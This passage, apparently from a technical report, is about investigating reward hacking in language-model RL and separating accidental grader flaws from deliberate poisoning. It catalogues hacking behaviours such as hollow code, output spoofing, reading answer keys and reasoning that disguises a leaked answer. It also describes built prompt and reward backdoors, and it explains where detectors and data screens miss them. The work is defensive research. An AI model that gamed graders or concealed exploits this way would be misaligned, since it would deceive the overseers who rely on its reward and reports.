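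EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports even slower learning. The non-profit lab wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable grader and put hints to the exploits in the task descriptions. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them. The gap between the exploitable grader's score and a secure grader's score rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that gap came from honest but buggy code rather than the intended exploits, because the exploitable graders also tested too little.

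A long flat stretch also makes it hard to tell when a loophole was introduced. The jump may come hundreds of steps after the flawed environment was added, even if nobody changed the files in between. The policy may have been learning something relevant during that time. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe a precursor to visible hacking in which the model learns to predict what the grader will accept. An investigator should check changes made just before the jump but shouldn't assume one of them caused it.

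### Predicting when hacking should begin

If ordinary loopholes take over at predictable times, an unusual onset might stand out. Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset before a training run begins. They collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the starting policy, the choice and order of tasks, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task. In most runs the policy could pass by supplying its own version of the test function, and in 20 it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples printed in the task. If $H_t$ is the share of rollouts that hack at step $t$, the onset is

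$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the billions of weights and tracks three probabilities for each task: that the policy solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated rollouts $B_t$ and updates the table of probabilities $S_t$ according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing habits, and $\beta$ lets a hack that succeeds on one task make hacking more likely on others. Both are functions fitted to real runs. The test used ten runs of the small model to predict eight recipes for the larger one, with 100 simulated runs per recipe.

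The simulator's predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3 per cent on average. Using five real runs of the target recipe to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5 per cent. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the real runs. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. That would happen if hacking never reached half the rollouts, because runs without an onset are counted as having one at the last step. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent.

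An investigator needs the early end of the distribution more than the median, and the simulator is less impressive there. When scored on predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, SimHack got 7.9 per cent and the five real runs got 8.3 per cent (lower is better). For one recipe with 32 rollouts per task, SimHack did about four times worse than the real runs.

The variation between training recipes matters most for interpreting a suspicious curve. With the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, task order or number of rollouts shifted the onset of hacking markedly. Hacking tended to start earlier when easy tasks came first or when each task had more rollouts. Four task orders that the team designed and chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent on average compared with four simpler orders, so the policy trained almost twice as long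 before hacking took over. The policy's initial rate of hacking was a poor guide on its own, because some policies that hacked more at the start reached the onset later. The toy model holds everything but $p_0$ fixed, whereas changing the real policy also changes what it can do honestly.

The same environment can therefore look alarming at one lab and ordinary at another. The recipe can also vary within a run, because samplers like the one in the Avalon-M1 run train more on environments whose reward is climbing. So it is safer to plot an environment's reward against the number of rollouts drawn from it than against the steps of the whole run.

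#### Using a predicted onset as a reference

A lab could run SimHack, or something like it, on a suspect environment and see where the observed onset of hacking falls among the simulated ones. Deng and colleagues report about 133 GPU-hours for their ten small runs and about 49 for a single run of the larger model. Environments where an agent works for hours would take far more compute. The lab would also need a reliable way to label rollouts as hacks, since the onset is defined by behaviour, not reward.

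The comparison would test only whether the real run differed from the reference runs. The simulator learns from reference runs in the same environment, loophole included, so it predicts how quickly the policy should find that loophole. If the onset comes far earlier than predicted, the lab may have used another version of the environment, or the starting model may already have learned to hack from its fine-tuning data, as in Khalifa's arithmetic experiment. If someone planted the loophole before delivery, the reference runs contain it too, and the onset looks normal.

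To judge whether a loophole is easier to find than accidental ones usually are, a lab would need a collection of past cases that it had traced to mundane causes, with the onset and recipe of each. No such public collection seems to exist. The curves from the experiments described here can't substitute for one, because researchers planted nearly all the loopholes to study them. SimHack has also been tested only on new recipes for the same pool of tasks, and predicting across different environments is probably much harder.

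Even a good reference would produce false alarms. Suppose a lab compares 200 environments with their predicted distributions and flags any whose onset is earlier than all 100 simulated ones. If nothing is wrong and the simulator is perfect, about two will be flagged by chance. A flagged environment deserves a closer look, but the cause could be an accidental flaw that is unusually easy to exploit, a change in the lab's own setup, a simulator that predicts onset too late, or deliberate poisoning. Whether the flagged environments share a supplier is separate evidence.

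### Whether held-out performance rises too

The first check on an anomalous curve is whether the policy also improves on tasks it hasn't trained on. In one environment in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. Training accuracy rose steeply, while accuracy on a test set stagnated or fluctuated.

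A 3-billion-parameter model solved 48.4 per cent of the test problems when trained without the leak, but only 5.7 per cent when trained with it. The second figure counts an answer only if it stayed correct when a wrong answer replaced the leaked one. That score had been 30.5 per cent at step 10, so the model lost skill as it came to rely on the shortcut.

The same divergence appeared in a set of multiple-choice logic questions where nobody had hidden anything. The policy could earn reward by guessing, and further training lowered its test accuracy from 45.6 to 44.3 per cent. In both cases, the gap between the two curves showed that reward had stopped measuring skill, but not whether the cause was a leak that researchers had planted or a weakness of the question format.

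Held-out scores depend heavily on which tasks are held out. The policy that scored 5.7 per cent got 67.9 per cent on maths problems that contained the leak. Held-out tasks from the same supplier may share the flaw, especially if the same script built them, and then the training and held-out curves rise together. It is safer to use similar tasks with a grader from another source, or the same tasks with the suspected loophole closed.

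A broad benchmark can also miss the problem. In experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while a policy trained without that bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares answers, the biased policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge model favors some of the same habits.

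Small held-out sets add noise. With 100 tasks and a pass rate near 40 per cent, the standard error is about 5 points, so a true gain of 3 points would be too small to detect. Held-out scores may also stay flat for innocent reasons, such as the policy memorising the training tasks or learning something too specific to transfer. A clear rise in held-out scores is good evidence that the policy has learned the task, but it doesn't rule out poisoning, since some poisons leave the curve looking normal.

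### What earlier research on backdoors found

The idea that speed might expose a planted behaviour predates RL on language models and comes from work on image classifiers. In that setting, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some training images and changes their labels so that the trained model gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10 per cent of a standard set of small images with nine different attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits each example. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones for all nine attacks, and the loss on the poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the data for six of them.

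They argue that this is a basic weakness of backdoors. A trigger works only if the model can learn it easily, and one fixed pattern that always goes with one label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of cats or lorries. Their defence picks out the 1 per cent of examples that the model learns most easily, and later trains the model to unlearn them. They found that deleting the low-loss examples instead didn't work, because some poisoned images still had a high loss, some attacks succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, and after enough training many clean images had a low loss too.

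Later tests weakened the rule. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a broad comparison of attacks and defences, found that models learned poisoned examples faster in most cases, and faster still when there were more of them. But for some versions of one of the simplest attacks, the loss on poisoned examples wasn't lower than on clean ones. In language models, *Setting the Trap* (2023) found that fewer than 20 per cent of the examples the defence isolated were poisoned. The rest were clean examples that happened to be easy. An investigator would make the same mistake by assuming that the fastest curve is the poisoned one.

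Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, arguing that without assumptions about what normal data look like, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In one example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection and left the labels correct. Each altered picture was plausible, since cats can wear hats, but the trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

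Another example used unmodified training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make the model answer "tennis ball", because of the images already in that class. An attacker could use that weakness just as easily as a planted one. By most definitions the tennis ball would be a backdoor, even though nobody planted it.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence therefore relies on some assumption and fails when that assumption is false. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network, others that the trigger is small or that the poison harms accuracy on clean data. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when one more example with that feature joins the training set. They accept that the method will find a natural feature instead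 if it is stronger than the trigger, but they don't see this as much of a loss, because that feature would make an even better trigger.

The steepest curve in a batch of environments points to the shortcut that most affects training, but it doesn't show whether someone planted that shortcut on purpose. A lab that only wants to protect its model can fix every such shortcut without knowing the cause, but a lab investigating a supplier has to work out which ones were deliberate. The audits described earlier suggest that most will be accidents.

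The indistinguishability argument also applies to RL. Carelessness and sabotage can produce identical environment files, and training on those files with the same recipe has the same chance of producing any given curve. The curve can provide evidence about intent only indirectly, by suggesting what kind of loophole the environment contains. Once an investigator has found the loophole and understands how it works, the speed of the climb gives no further evidence about who put it there or why.

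The claim that models learn planted material faster does not carry over well from classifiers to RL. A classifier is shown the label of every poisoned image, even if it would not have guessed it, but an RL policy is rewarded for an exploit only after trying it. This is why policies ignored two of the eight planted biases in the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues. Li's team also compared examples within one dataset under identical training, while a lab usually compares environments that differ in difficulty, length and honest pass rate.

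Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that the defender has only the data. An investigator at a lab can read the rollouts and the grader's code, and ask the supplier who wrote that code and when.

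## What do the model's rollouts reveal?

Rollouts record what the policy did to earn its reward. Comparing a few dozen high-scoring ones from before and after the climb often shows whether the policy is doing the task. To judge intent, the investigator has to look for rewarded behaviour that a search for easy reward wouldn't produce.

### What ordinary hacking looks like

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 successful hacks in *Terminal Wrench* into eleven categories. A hack can belong to several categories, and belongs to 1.8 on average.

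| Category | Hacks | Share | What the rollout contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | 62% | Code that passes the tests but has no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | 29% | Expected output written in without computing it |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | 23% | Work that fits the wording of the task and defeats its purpose |
| Structural extraction | 529 | 15% | Reading of the grader's source or the answer key |
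| Binary hijacking | 428 | 12% | Replacement or patching of system programs and libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | 9% | A trivially simple method that happens to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | 9% | Changes to shared files or state |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | 9% | Dead code that satisfies a text check |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | 6% | Manipulated timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | 2% | Weaker security alongside a report of compliance |
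| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | 1% | An exploit presented as legitimate work |

Most of these hacks save effort, and elaborate attacks on the system are a minority. For example, an empty function that returns what the test expects takes less work than a real one. However, the models in this dataset had instructions to cheat.

The wrong fixes that Rajan found in public training data are closer to what RL would reinforce, since they come from agents doing ordinary work. One patch makes an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another recognises the test's random seeds and returns hardcoded answers. A third loads only 400 of the 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens) that the program should load. Models that Rajan asked to cheat produced similar patches, such as a query rewriter consisting of a table of the 16 tested queries, and a security option that rejects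 only the two arguments the tests try. Many of these patches would fail if the seed, the path or the list of queries changed.

Hacking also tends to produce failed attempts. Even when told to cheat, the frontier models in *Terminal Wrench* got no reward in 1,441 of 6,289 attempts. In a training run, an investigator would expect the first successful exploits to appear among failed variants, with different rollouts trying different versions of the trick before one version takes over. Nobody seems to have measured how regular this pattern is, and one lucky attempt could also spread quickly.

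A deliberately planted loophole of a common type leaves the same record in the rollouts as an accidental one. Whether a contractor leaves an answer key readable on purpose or by mistake, the rollouts show a policy reading it. Research on reward hacking relies on this similarity. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) embeds loopholes in existing environments so that a program can check with certainty whether a model used them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives the policy write access to its own evaluator without prompting it to use that access. Both plant loopholes to study hacking in general, which makes sense only if the policy's behaviour doesn't depend on why the loophole exists. Rollouts therefore can't distinguish a saboteur from a careless builder when the loophole is of a common type, but they help when the attacker wanted the policy to learn something more specific.

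### Signs that easy reward does not explain

Reward may depend on a feature that has nothing to do with the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a coding environment whose grader accepted any program containing the word "else", and a maths environment whose grader accepted any negative number. In the maths environment, policies learned to put a minus sign in front of the answer without changing the rest of their reasoning. Arbitrary rules like these look planted, and these were, but careless graders also reward irrelevant features. The 312 cases of keyword gaming in *Terminal Wrench* come from benchmarks that nobody is known to have sabotaged, and Wang, Hao and colleagues cite real rubric-based systems in which policies drifted towards long answers, flattery and self-praise. So it helps to ask whether an honest builder could have ended up with the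 rule. A language model judge can easily give high scores to answers that are merely long or confident. A grader seems less likely to favour one company's products by accident.

The policy may also do something wasteful or harmful that shouldn't raise its score. Harm alone is weak evidence of deliberate poisoning. Rajan's wrong fixes include a login service that no longer requires an encrypted connection or checks the signature method, and a cookie sent to every subdomain although the setting exists to prevent that. Both are security holes that passed because the tests didn't check for them, but they are also omissions, which save the policy work. An extra action, such as contacting an outside address or copying data somewhere, takes additional steps and needs a different explanation. It might be a harmless habit that happened to occur in successful rollouts, since the update reinforces everything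 in them. If it persists in most high-reward rollouts and is missing from most failures, the grader may be rewarding it.

A third kind of evidence is information that the policy had no apparent way to find. Suppose it submits a random password of eight lowercase letters that appears in no file it opened. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so a million random guesses would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including the right one. The password almost certainly came from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier stage of training. Information that looks impossible to obtain is sometimes easy to reconstruct, however. On one science task, a model regenerated the grader's hidden text because the grader had produced it from a fixed random seed. On a cipher task, the hidden text came from sentences that the agent could read. A model may also remember a public benchmark, as OpenAI found with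 SWE-bench Verified. An investigator should search for the earliest appearance of each suspicious item in the prompt, the files, the tool outputs and the data used in earlier training before concluding that it has no source.

Prompts sometimes contain instructions or examples that lead straight to the exploit. These deserve attention because in ordinary hacking the policy usually has to discover the loophole itself. The cause may still be a simple mistake, such as a leftover debugging note or a worked example copied from another project. The environment could also come from a research testbed. EleutherAI put hints to its exploits in the task descriptions, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes with a public benchmark suite. A lab that collects environments from open repositories might pick up such an environment without noticing. In that case, someone did plant the loophole on purpose,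 but without meaning to harm the lab.

The same odd feature may earn reward in otherwise unrelated tasks. Accidental loopholes depend on the details of particular tests, so one rarely works on both a database task and an essay. The most likely innocent cause is a shared component, typically one judge model or scoring template used for all the tasks. Replacing the judge is a quick way to check. If the feature still earns reward under several unrelated graders, an accident becomes an unlikely explanation.

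### Testing a suspicion

The most direct test is to remove or replace the suspect feature and grade again. Wang, Joshi and colleagues define a hack as a response that earns the reward with the loophole present and fails without it. If the loophole is a leaked answer in the prompt, they replace it with a wrong one, as Wang, Pham and colleagues did, and run the policy again. This is stricter than deleting the leak, because a policy that copies the hint will fail. If the loophole is in the grader, they score the same response with a grader that lacks it.

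An investigator who doesn't yet have a clean grader can edit the response instead. If $y_i$ is a response with the suspect feature and $y_i'$ is the same response without it, the average effect on reward is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[R(y_i) - R(y_i')\right]$$

A large $\Delta$ suggests that the grader rewards the feature itself, provided the edit did no other damage. Deleting every "else" from a program, for example, would break it even if the grader didn't reward the word. The reverse test avoids this problem by adding the feature to failed responses, in a place where it does nothing, and checking whether they start to pass. If the grader is a language model, each version needs to be graded several times because the scores vary.

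Rajan describes a method that, unlike this test, doesn't require guessing which feature matters. It corrupts the outputs of a known good solution in standard ways (scaling, added noise, missing values, shuffled rows) and runs every corrupted version through the real grader. In a trial with 780 corrupted outputs on 40 science tasks, 35 graders accepted nothing clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. Another gave full reward when the main results had been replaced with missing values, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table.

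The next step is to score the rollouts with an independent grader. Deng and colleagues count a rollout as correct only if it passes the full test suite without using the loophole. They label the starting model's attempts at the same problems in the same way, with 1,024 attempts per problem in one environment and 256 in the other. If the starting model already uses the exploit occasionally, the exploit's later spread can be explained without intent. But if the exploit is absent from these samples, the model could still have discovered it by chance during training. An exploit with a probability of 0.001 on each attempt would appear at least once in 1,024 attempts only 64 per cent of the time, and in 256 attempts 23 per cent of the time.

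The independent grader needs checking too. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9 per cent of the tests with a clear result failed on the correct fix. A second model then judged whether the tests blocked the exploits. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong. Any replacement grader should therefore first accept a known good solution and reject a known exploit.

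It also helps to know when the behaviour began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches a training log for this point. The log contains the step, prompt, output, score and scoring rubric of each sampled rollout, but no information about the bias that the researchers added to the reward. The agent compares early and late rollouts, proposes what has changed (more self-praise, for instance), and measures how common that feature is at several points. It then narrows down the interval in which the feature spread and reads high-scoring rollouts from that interval. If the rollouts support none of its hypotheses, it raises no alert.

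The best version's estimate of when hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps across six runs. Its largest error was 82 steps, in a run where the policy adopted the rewarded format slowly and the reference was uncertain by more than 100 steps. Monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, probably because a single flattering answer looks normal unless it is compared with earlier steps, when such answers were rare. One general coding agent placed the onset at step 158 when the reference was 460. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

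Once the investigator knows roughly when the exploit began, they can read the first rollouts that used it. If those rollouts include clumsy partial versions, the policy probably found the exploit by trial and error. If the exploit is complete from the beginning, the policy may have copied it from the prompt, a file or earlier training data. A complete first version doesn't prove that someone planted the exploit, because a simple exploit has no partial versions.

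The last test is whether the behaviour also appears outside the environment. The investigator prompts the trained policy and its starting checkpoint on unrelated subjects, with and without the suspect feature, and compares the answers. General misbehaviour is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary reward hacking can spread too, as in the 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and others. A behaviour that appears only with one irrelevant feature, and brings no advantage in the new setting, is much stronger evidence, because this pattern fits a planted trigger. The policies that Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained also behaved differently when a leaked answer was present, but the leak helped them get the reward. A negative result covers only the features that the investigator tried.

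### Two poisonings that researchers built

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned the training prompts and left the grader unchanged. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses rule-based checks such as comparing a final answer with a reference. They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or coding problems, or 1.5 to 2.4 per cent of the data. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data, and 200 worked about equally well across the dataset sizes they tried.

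Five models trained on poisoned data gave harmful answers to 61 to 76 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for the same models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, their scores on safety and general benchmarks were within about a point of the clean runs. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, the general score was 65.0 with the poison and 64.7 without. Overall reward curves also looked normal. An environment can therefore be poisoned even when its grader code is clean.

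Traces of poisoning are easiest to find in the prompts. The method needs long instructions, while most backdoors in supervised training (where the model learns to imitate example answers) use a short trigger. Guo and colleagues accept that this makes their triggers easier to detect, even when disguised. A maths problem with a page of rules, worked examples and an unrelated harmful request attached would stand out to anyone who sorted the prompts by length and read the longest. The rollouts would contain a correct answer alongside harmful text that had nothing to do with the problem. Rewards within the poisoned groups became more uniform during training, but this also happens when a policy learns a task legitimately.

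Defences that act on the trained model worked less well, lowering the attack's success by only about 10 per cent on average. Reading the prompts before training takes fewer resources and looks more promising against this attack design, though a different design might not need such long instructions.

The other demonstration, *Insider Training*, puts the poison in the reward. In this study from LASR Labs, a London research programme, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model to write concisely. The grader also gave higher scores to responses that spoke well of a chosen subject, either the United Kingdom or turkeys, and some of the training prompts invited the model to mention that subject. With only 500 training prompts, a quarter of them poisoned, the model came to prefer the subject in more than 40 per cent of comparison questions, up from about 20 per cent.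 It also became more concise, as intended. Its scores on a general knowledge test fell by 10 to 15 points, which an attentive lab might notice.

The team then tried to find the poisoned prompts before training with three screens. One used a language model to check for suspicious themes, one checked for words with unusual frequencies, and one checked for prompts closer in meaning to each other than to a clean reference set. For comparison, the team also deleted a random tenth of the data. The table gives the share of poisoned prompts removed, followed by the share of clean prompts removed.

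| Screen | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, 50% poisoned, prompts from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Similarity of meaning | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The similarity screen worked well for turkeys, an unusual subject that formed a tight cluster. For the UK, most of the screens removed about as many poisoned prompts as random deletion, though far fewer clean ones. They also didn't reduce the effect on the trained model any more clearly than random deletion did. Draganov and colleagues think the changes in the UK runs may have been chance variation between training runs.

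Unusual data isn't necessarily poisoned, either. The team ran two of the screens on an ordinary collection of harmful requests, the kind labs use to teach models to refuse. The word-frequency screen, set to flag 10 per cent of clean data, flagged 77.6 per cent of these requests, and the similarity screen flagged 13.6 per cent. A similar problem would arise with any environment on a specialised subject.

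These screens cover only the prompts, but the bias was mainly in the scores. An investigator who has the rollouts can compare how often each word or subject appears in high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the same prompt. This comparison should make a grader that favours turkeys much easier to detect, though nobody in the study tried it.

### How far to trust a model that looks for hacks

Labs have too many rollouts to read by hand, so they use language models to detect reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models on 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. The models' AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random hack a higher score than a random clean response, ranged from 0.817 to 0.962 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The two best models with complete results classified about 93 per cent of responses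 correctly and flagged 2 to 4 per cent of clean responses, while the weakest flagged 35 per cent.

Detectors did worse on the data most like agentic RL, two collections of long records with many tool calls. On these, the four strongest detectors tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. The collections also differ in subject, length and labelling, so tool use may not be the only reason for the drop. Detectors recognised code that rewrites the grader almost perfectly, but were much weaker on hacks that changed timeouts or other parts of the surrounding system, although there were only 43 examples of the latter.

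Training a detector on past hacks doesn't reliably solve this. Quan's team fine-tuned a small model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. AUROC rose on five of the held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. A detector tuned on a lab's old cases may likewise get worse on a new supplier's environments.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common hacking is in the rollouts it checks. In the *Terminal Wrench* experiments, a judge with access to the full record caught 82 per cent of hacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean rollouts. If 1 per cent of 10,000 rollouts are hacks, this gives 82 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If half are hacks, as after the curve has climbed, 94 per cent of alarms are correct. Detectors are therefore good at confirming a hack that has already spread, but poor at finding the first rollouts that used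 it. The labels in both studies separate hacking from clean work, so neither study measures whether a detector can recognise a planted loophole.

Part of this accuracy comes from the model's written reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues found that when they removed all commentary, leaving only commands and their outputs, the judge's catch rate at the same false-alarm rate fell from 82 to 44 per cent. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning helped one detector and hurt another, but reasoning on its own was a weak signal, with AUROC between 0.588 and 0.655. It seems safest to show the judge both the reasoning and the actions, and have it rely on the actions. The judge prompt in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) follows this principle by instructing the judge not to treat the model's explanations as faithful accounts of what it did.

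The reasoning can also hide the exploit entirely. Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe policies that worked through a maths problem in plausible steps, then made a mistake that led to the leaked answer. The grader checked only the final answer, so the policies were not rewarded for hiding the exploit. This kind of concealment is therefore poor evidence of an attacker.

Their own detector cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often that answer earns the reward, so it doesn't rely on the hack being mentioned in the reasoning. A policy that copies a leaked answer can give it almost at once, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning first. The method flags a response if it earns the reward earlier than was typical for the starting model. On maths problems with a leak in the prompt, the detector's F1 score (which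 combines hits and false alarms, maximum 1) was close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a model that read the reasoning. On coding problems, the detector scored about 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1.

The same measurement helped find a loophole nobody had pointed out. The team trained a policy on maths problems, about a quarter of which included the answer disguised as a problem ID. They split the responses into two clusters by how early the reward became available and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it identified the ID. When the clusters came from the monitor that read the reasoning, the language model didn't find it. This leak was simple. The method works less well on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess without much reasoning. It also loses sensitivity if the starting model already exploits the loophole, because the baseline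 is then too high.

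## What do the grader's code and its history reveal?

An investigator who has found the loophole can read the code that creates it to judge whether an honest programmer could plausibly have written it. The code's history shows who wrote it and whether the change went through the supplier's normal process. The two kinds of evidence may conflict, for example when a flaw that looks like a slip has no proper record, or when a routine ticket explains an odd branch.

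### Reading the code

Most mistakes in graders are omissions, which can happen without any motive. The author didn't think of a case, accepted any output that contains the right number somewhere, or copied a test from a template and forgot to change a file path. The same mistake tends to appear elsewhere, for example in other tests copied from that template. A careless grader also often rejects some correct answers, since nobody tuned it to be lenient or strict.

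Extra code, such as a branch that gives reward on a rare input, is harder to explain because someone had to decide to write it. If the branch fires on one input in 1,000, a reviewer who tries 100 inputs has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching it, while a training run with 50,000 rollouts reaches it about 50 times. An ordinary bug in a rare case escapes review in the same way, so rarity isn't evidence of intent. The condition that triggers the branch matters more. In a calendar task, a branch for one company's name has no obvious purpose, unlike one for leap years, though a developer may have added it to debug a failing case and forgotten to remove it.

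Concealed constants, such as an encoded string, look more suspicious than they are. Developers have a good reason to hide the reference answer, because a policy that can read it will use it. The investigator should decode the string. If it is the reference answer, it was hidden for an honest reason, but the supplier needs to explain an unrelated phrase.

Some graders behave differently during inspection and during training. An investigator can test for this by running the same saved attempts through the grader in both setups and comparing the scores and running times. If they differ, the next step is to find the condition that causes the difference. It may be harmless, such as a demo mode that skips slow tests. A grader that scores differently when the network is down probably has a bug, but one that checks for the buyer's review tools is very hard to explain innocently.

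Code can also show that a loophole was planted for research rather than sabotage. Research testbeds such as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) include a program that flags every use of their built-in loopholes, which a saboteur would have no reason to add.

These features rarely settle the question, because a competent attacker can write a flaw that looks like an accident, and the best-known example is only one character long.

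### The Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003 the developers of Linux kept the master copy of the kernel in BitKeeper. BitMover, the company behind BitKeeper, maintained an automatic copy in an older system, CVS, for contributors who didn't want to use BitKeeper. Every change in the CVS copy carried a pointer to its record in the master. On 5 November a routine comparison of checksums flagged one file in the copy. Larry McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, reported that the three latest entries in the file's log had no pointer. They carried the name of David Miller, a kernel developer, who denied making them. One log message was an apology for working on the wrong file, and the other two were empty.

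The net change was two new lines in wait4, a function programs use to wait for other programs. The lines looked like a check that returned an error for a forbidden combination of options. But the check used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, instead of the double equals sign that compares two values. As a result, a program that passed this combination would gain system administrator privileges.

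The missing record first drew attention to the lines, but McVoy overlooked the character and called the matter no big deal in his first message. Other readers of the mailing list recognised the backdoor about two hours later, after someone had asked to see the lines.

Once people examined the code, its content supported the suspicion. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out that wait4 has no reason to touch the user's identity. One developer noticed an extra pair of parentheses that stopped the compiler from warning about the assignment, and another noticed that the next line of the function overwrote the error code. This suggests testing a supposed typo by correcting it and seeing what the code then does. A line with a real typo usually does something sensible once fixed, but here the corrected lines would have done nothing.

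Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) concludes that the code change was definitely an attempt to insert a backdoor, and that nobody will probably ever know who made it. A reader objected in the comments that a trusted developer short of sleep might have skipped the approval process. That seems unlikely, because the altered copy of the code was an automatic export that nobody had reason to edit, the server showed possible signs of a break-in, and no one came forward. The investigators could establish intent without identifying a culprit, and a lab investigating a supplier may well end up in the same position.

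A line's content is weaker evidence of poisoning in a grader. A function that waits for programs would not normally need to handle user identities, but a grader exists to set the reward, so a line that changes the reward is expected there. The comparable warning sign would be an action unrelated to scoring, such as connecting to an outside address.

### xz, 2024

The backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program, shows how little a clean record can prove. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that remote logins on some test systems had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds and tracing the delay to the backdoor.

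The xz attacker used the name Jia Tan. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, could change the code directly by the end of 2022, and published releases from March 2023. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the time of the attack in February 2024, Jia Tan was one of the two people who could approve changes.

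Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, inside binary files that looked like test data. The project had long kept handmade test files, so two more unreadable ones weren't surprising, but Freund noticed that no test in that release used them. The instruction that activated them was only in the released package. Such packages normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file wasn't suspicious in itself, but this one differed from the usual version. The backdoor worked only in certain kinds of build and stayed inactive under several debugging conditions, which Freund thought was meant to hinder investigators.

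Jia Tan also broke the detection of a Linux security feature by putting a small syntax error in the program that tested for it, so the build always treated the feature as missing. This flaw passes the test that the 2003 lines fail, because the check makes sense once the error is fixed. The error is suspicious only because of the author's other work.

How much a missing record matters therefore depends on how often it is missing from innocent changes. Suppose 10 of a supplier's 2,000 changes lack a review record, and that someone who plants a flaw avoids review a quarter of the time. Both figures are invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the finding is if the flaw was planted than if it was an accident, is then

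$$\frac{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{planted})}{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{accident})} = \frac{0.25}{0.005} = 50$$

The true ratio for a missing review record would probably be lower, since unreviewed changes also contain more ordinary bugs. If a supplier skips review for half its changes, that ratio can't exceed 2. For an intact record, the ratio is 0.75/0.995, or about 0.75, which barely reduces the suspicion.

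### A provenance check for an environment

The first comparison needs three copies of the grader: the supplier's repository at the commit it says it built the environment from, the files as delivered, and the files used in training. The third copy matters because the lab may have introduced the flaw itself, for example in one of the many repairs that a team like Zarov's makes during a run. It is better to compare the grader's files one by one than to compare whole container images, which often don't rebuild identically because the build fetches the newest package versions. If the repository is clean and the delivered copy isn't, the flaw entered during packaging or delivery.

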